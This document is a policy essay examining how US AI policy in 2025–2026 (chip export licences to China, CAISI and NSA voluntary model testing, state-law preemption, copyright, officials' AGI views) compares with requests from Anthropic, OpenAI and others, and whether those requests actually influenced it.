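Approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, and the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). But Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

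If all the approved chips arrived, Chinese companies would gain almost 18 times the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Tencent's share alone would be three times DeepSeek's total. The chips would arrive in 2026 and 2027, the years Amodei considered decisive. An administration that shared his forecast and his view of China would be very unlikely to have granted those licences.

The November 2026 rule is closer to Anthropic's position. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by using data centres in other countries, a gap that Amodei and Pottinger had asked Trump to close. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk of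 smuggling. All five had been in tier 2 of the diffusion rule, so the department brought back some limits by country, but for a handful of countries instead of most of the world.

The rule seems inconsistent with the licences for Tencent and Alibaba. One explanation is that officials can choose the buyer and the number of chips when they license a sale, but not when the chips are in a rented data centre in Malaysia. That would explain why they want control over sales to China, but not why they approved so many.

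### From the AI Safety Institute to the NSA

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Plan then put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks and told federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, both of which Anthropic had asked for.

CAISI kept the agreements its predecessor had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, but renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with three more companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before their release.

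Four weeks later Trump gave the main role in testing models' hacking abilities to a different agency. Under Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the scheme should work:

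1. Officials develop a classified set of tests and choose the score at which a model is covered.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen their defences.

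Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI called for mandatory testing that same month, so by then the two companies wanted stricter rules than the White House would accept.

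The White House finished the framework on 3 August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how thorough the tests are or whether any developer has stayed out.

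CAISI still does some work on weapons risks. In October the data company Scale AI published a test of models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which calls the centre CAISSI. The centre had a newly appointed director in May, but by November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic had asked the government to keep and strengthen the institute, but the government kept it without strengthening it.

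### State laws and copyright

The companies that wanted federal law to override state AI laws came closest to succeeding in mid-2025, when Congress considered the ten-year moratorium that Amodei opposed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from Trump's policy bill.

Three weeks later the White House used the Plan to pursue a similar end without Congress. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission whether state AI laws interfered with the agency's work. IAPP judged that this took the moratorium as far as possible without legislation. But the Plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", which it does not define.

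Trump tried again in December 2025 with an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the state rules inconsistent and costly. Overriding them still generally required an act of Congress, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking one in the autumn of 2026.

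The Plan does not mention copyright, although it was the main concern of individual commenters. In his speech on the day of the launch, Trump said that enforcing copyright should not go so far as to hold back innovation, according to IAPP. The remark favored OpenAI and Google, but courts do not have to follow it.

### What officials said about AGI

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, was the best-known official to expect something like AGI during Trump's term, but he had already left office when he said so. He told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that he doubted that within four years AI would do almost every mental task a person can, though he expected something close to it.

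Trump's advisers were more dismissive. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because no leading model was pulling far ahead of the others. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had been effectively disproved. Neither argument was strong, because a close race between companies is compatible with fast progress by all of them, and one disappointing model is little evidence about the next two years.

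In 2026 officials changed their vocabulary more than their forecasts. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, noted that technology executives, including Amodei and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed a separate accord at the same time.

Trump thought that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and his order applies the new name, "super intelligence", to whatever US law already defined as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He did not mean that machines had surpassed people. The legal definition includes software far weaker than ChatGPT, and Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a better one for Congress.

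Trump has since sounded slightly more cautious. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 4 December he said AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". These remarks are still not a forecast. The clearest change in 2026 is in the government's measures against hacking. Executive Order 14409 cites the abilities of advanced models to justify them, but does not mention AGI or predict when it will arrive.

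### Why a match doesn't prove influence

When many organisations ask for the same thing and the government does it, nobody can tell whose letter mattered, or whether any did. IAPP compared the Plan with 755 comments from organisations and found widespread calls for more electricity, training for workers and cooperation between government and industry, all of which are in the Plan. It had earlier found the same overlap among the letters published in March. Several companies and industry groups, including the American Bankers Association, wanted one federal law, often citing the same count of nearly 800 state bills.

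Some of the requests were already policy. The Plan lists changes the administration had made to environmental reviews before July and rules on federal use of AI it had already relaxed. Other ideas had been circulating in Congress. A bipartisan House task force made 89 recommendations in December 2024, before Trump took office, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) found that many align with the Plan.

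More than one organisation can also claim credit for the same policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* lists the proposal to check the location of chips among the think tank's recommendations that the White House plan "incorporates". The think tank may have influenced the plan, but "incorporates" is its own description of a similarity between the two.

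IAPP also found prominent items in the Plan that few organisations had asked for, such as the campaign against "woke AI", and common requests that the White House ignored, including a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Officials evidently chose from the comments according to their own priorities. Because IAPP compared broad themes, it could have missed a sentence that an official copied from one company's letter.

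A recommendation in the Plan is better evidence of a company's influence when few others asked for it. Anthropic's proposal that intelligence agencies prioritize monitoring foreign AI projects is more distinctive than a call for faster permits, and the Plan includes a similar recommendation. But the release of R1 had already given the agencies reason to watch Chinese AI. The Plan does not include the most distinctive request, 50 gigawatts of power by 2027.

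### Adopted without the forecast, refused despite it

The White House mostly adopted requests that would make sense even if powerful AI were not expected soon: faster permits, wider use of AI in federal offices, voluntary testing and protection against theft. Google had asked for most of these without giving a date for AGI.

The requests that relied most on a near date mostly failed. The government did not adopt Anthropic's electricity target, and it blocked sales of the H20 chip to China for only three months before allowing sales of a better one. OpenAI warned that China meant to lead in AI by 2030, but it did not get a federal law overriding state laws, and the Plan did not back its position on fair use. Congress and the courts, however, had more say over those two matters than the White House did.

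Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked outright for compulsory testing until June 2026. Trump's order that month created a voluntary testing scheme built around the risk of hacking. This shows that officials shared Amodei's concern about hacking, but they still let each company decline testing.
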